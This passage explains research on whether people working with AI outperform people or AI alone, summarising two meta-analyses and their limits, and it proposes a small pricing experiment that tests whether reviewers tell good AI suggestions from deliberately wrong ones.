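g = [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)] × (M₁ − M₂) / s

In the example with 30 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, people's scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points. With ten people per group, a rise from 70% to 75% gives a g of about 0.30. The same rise would give a larger g if scores varied less, so g doesn't measure the number of extra correct decisions.

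*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, range −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy. The shortfall was 0.27 for decisions between fixed options.

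The average combines two opposite results. The combination of people and AI fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better than the people, but beat both by 0.46 when the people were better. Accepting suggestions at random could not produce that gain. People who are good at a task seem to be better at telling which suggestions to use.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis to cover generative AI, such as language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all different from those in the earlier analysis.

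| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second comparison could include only 171 of the newer results, from 54 experiments, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The shortfall remained when eight unusual experiments were left out, but it fell to 0.20, so its size depends a good deal on a few studies.

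In both analyses, well over 90% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average result is a poor forecast for any one tool. A team should expect quite different results depending on whether its model is better or worse than its reviewers.

The estimated gain over people alone is probably also too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, as would happen if significant results were more likely to be published. A standard method for filling in missing studies added none in the 2026 analysis, but as Vaccaro and colleagues say, that doesn't rule out selective publication. They found no clear sign of the same pattern when comparing the combination with the better of the person or the model alone.

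Language models did most of the 2026 analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the papers, and GPT-6 Astra read them and extracted the numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, then checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those made at screening and 83% of those made after full reading, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten. The researchers' own checks were equally small.

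Neither analysis isolates suggested revisions. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after the AI's input, but the analysis doesn't report separate results for people who had committed to an answer first. The 2026 analysis includes writing and other creative work, where there may be no initial decision to revise. Both compare final performance, so they can't separate helpful changes of answer from harmful ones, or the effect of a suggestion from the effect of reconsidering the decision.

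### A study that a small team could run

A small team can still test whether reviewers tell good suggestions from bad ones if it learns as much as it can from each reviewer. Pricing decisions suit this better than yes-or-no decisions because each revision shows how much the reviewer changed the price.

Suppose the team has 24 reviewers and 30 flats with known listing prices. Each reviewer prices all 30 alone. The program excludes any flat the reviewer priced within 10% of the listing price and randomly divides the rest into three equal sets. For the first set, it shows a figure halfway between the reviewer's price and the listing price. For the second, it shows a figure equally far from the reviewer's price but in the wrong direction. For the third, it asks the reviewer to look again and shows no figure. The flats appear in mixed order, and the reviewer gets no feedback until the end.

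In the instructions, the team should tell reviewers that the figures vary in quality, without giving a false accuracy rate. Afterwards, the team should tell them which figures were wrong.

The main measure is each reviewer's average weight of advice for the good figures minus their average for the bad ones. Someone pulled equally by any number would score about zero. The team has to correct this score because reviewers may drift towards the listing price just by looking again, which would raise the weight for good figures and lower it for bad ones. The third set measures this drift as a share of the distance to the figure the program would have shown, and the team subtracts it from the score twice.

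Each reviewer now contributes one number, so it no longer matters that one person's decisions tend to be alike. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is a guess, 24 people give a confidence interval of about ±0.15. The study would then have a good chance of detecting a difference if reviewers moved 60% of the way to good figures and 40% of the way to bad ones. A short pilot can replace the guess with an estimate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a pilot with 57 people. The researchers used it to simulate studies of different sizes, then settled on at least 300 people for their more complicated question.

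The average of the two weights is also worth reporting because it shows how far reviewers move toward a figure, whether it is good or bad. Not all of this movement is anchoring, since a reviewer who can't tell which figures are bad has some reason to give weight to each. The design also can't show how often reviewers would be misled in normal use, because half the figures are wrong, which will probably make reviewers warier than a good tool would.

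The team should choose its main measure and its reasons for excluding people before it sees the results. Exclusions can distort a comparison between groups. One experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) excluded 143 people who worked without AI and only 66 from the three groups with AI combined. If the people who remained in the group without AI were unusually careful, AI would look less helpful than it was. When every reviewer sees all three sets of flats, excluding a reviewer removes the same person from each side of the comparison.

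After the session, a researcher can talk with each reviewer for ten minutes about a bad figure they followed and a good one they refused. If possible, the team should repeat the study with new people. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) repeated its study because its classes were too small to detect modest effects, and looked for trends that appeared in both rounds. Two rounds of 24 reviewers would narrow the interval to about ±0.1, and if the first round exposed a fault in the summary page, the team could fix it before the second.
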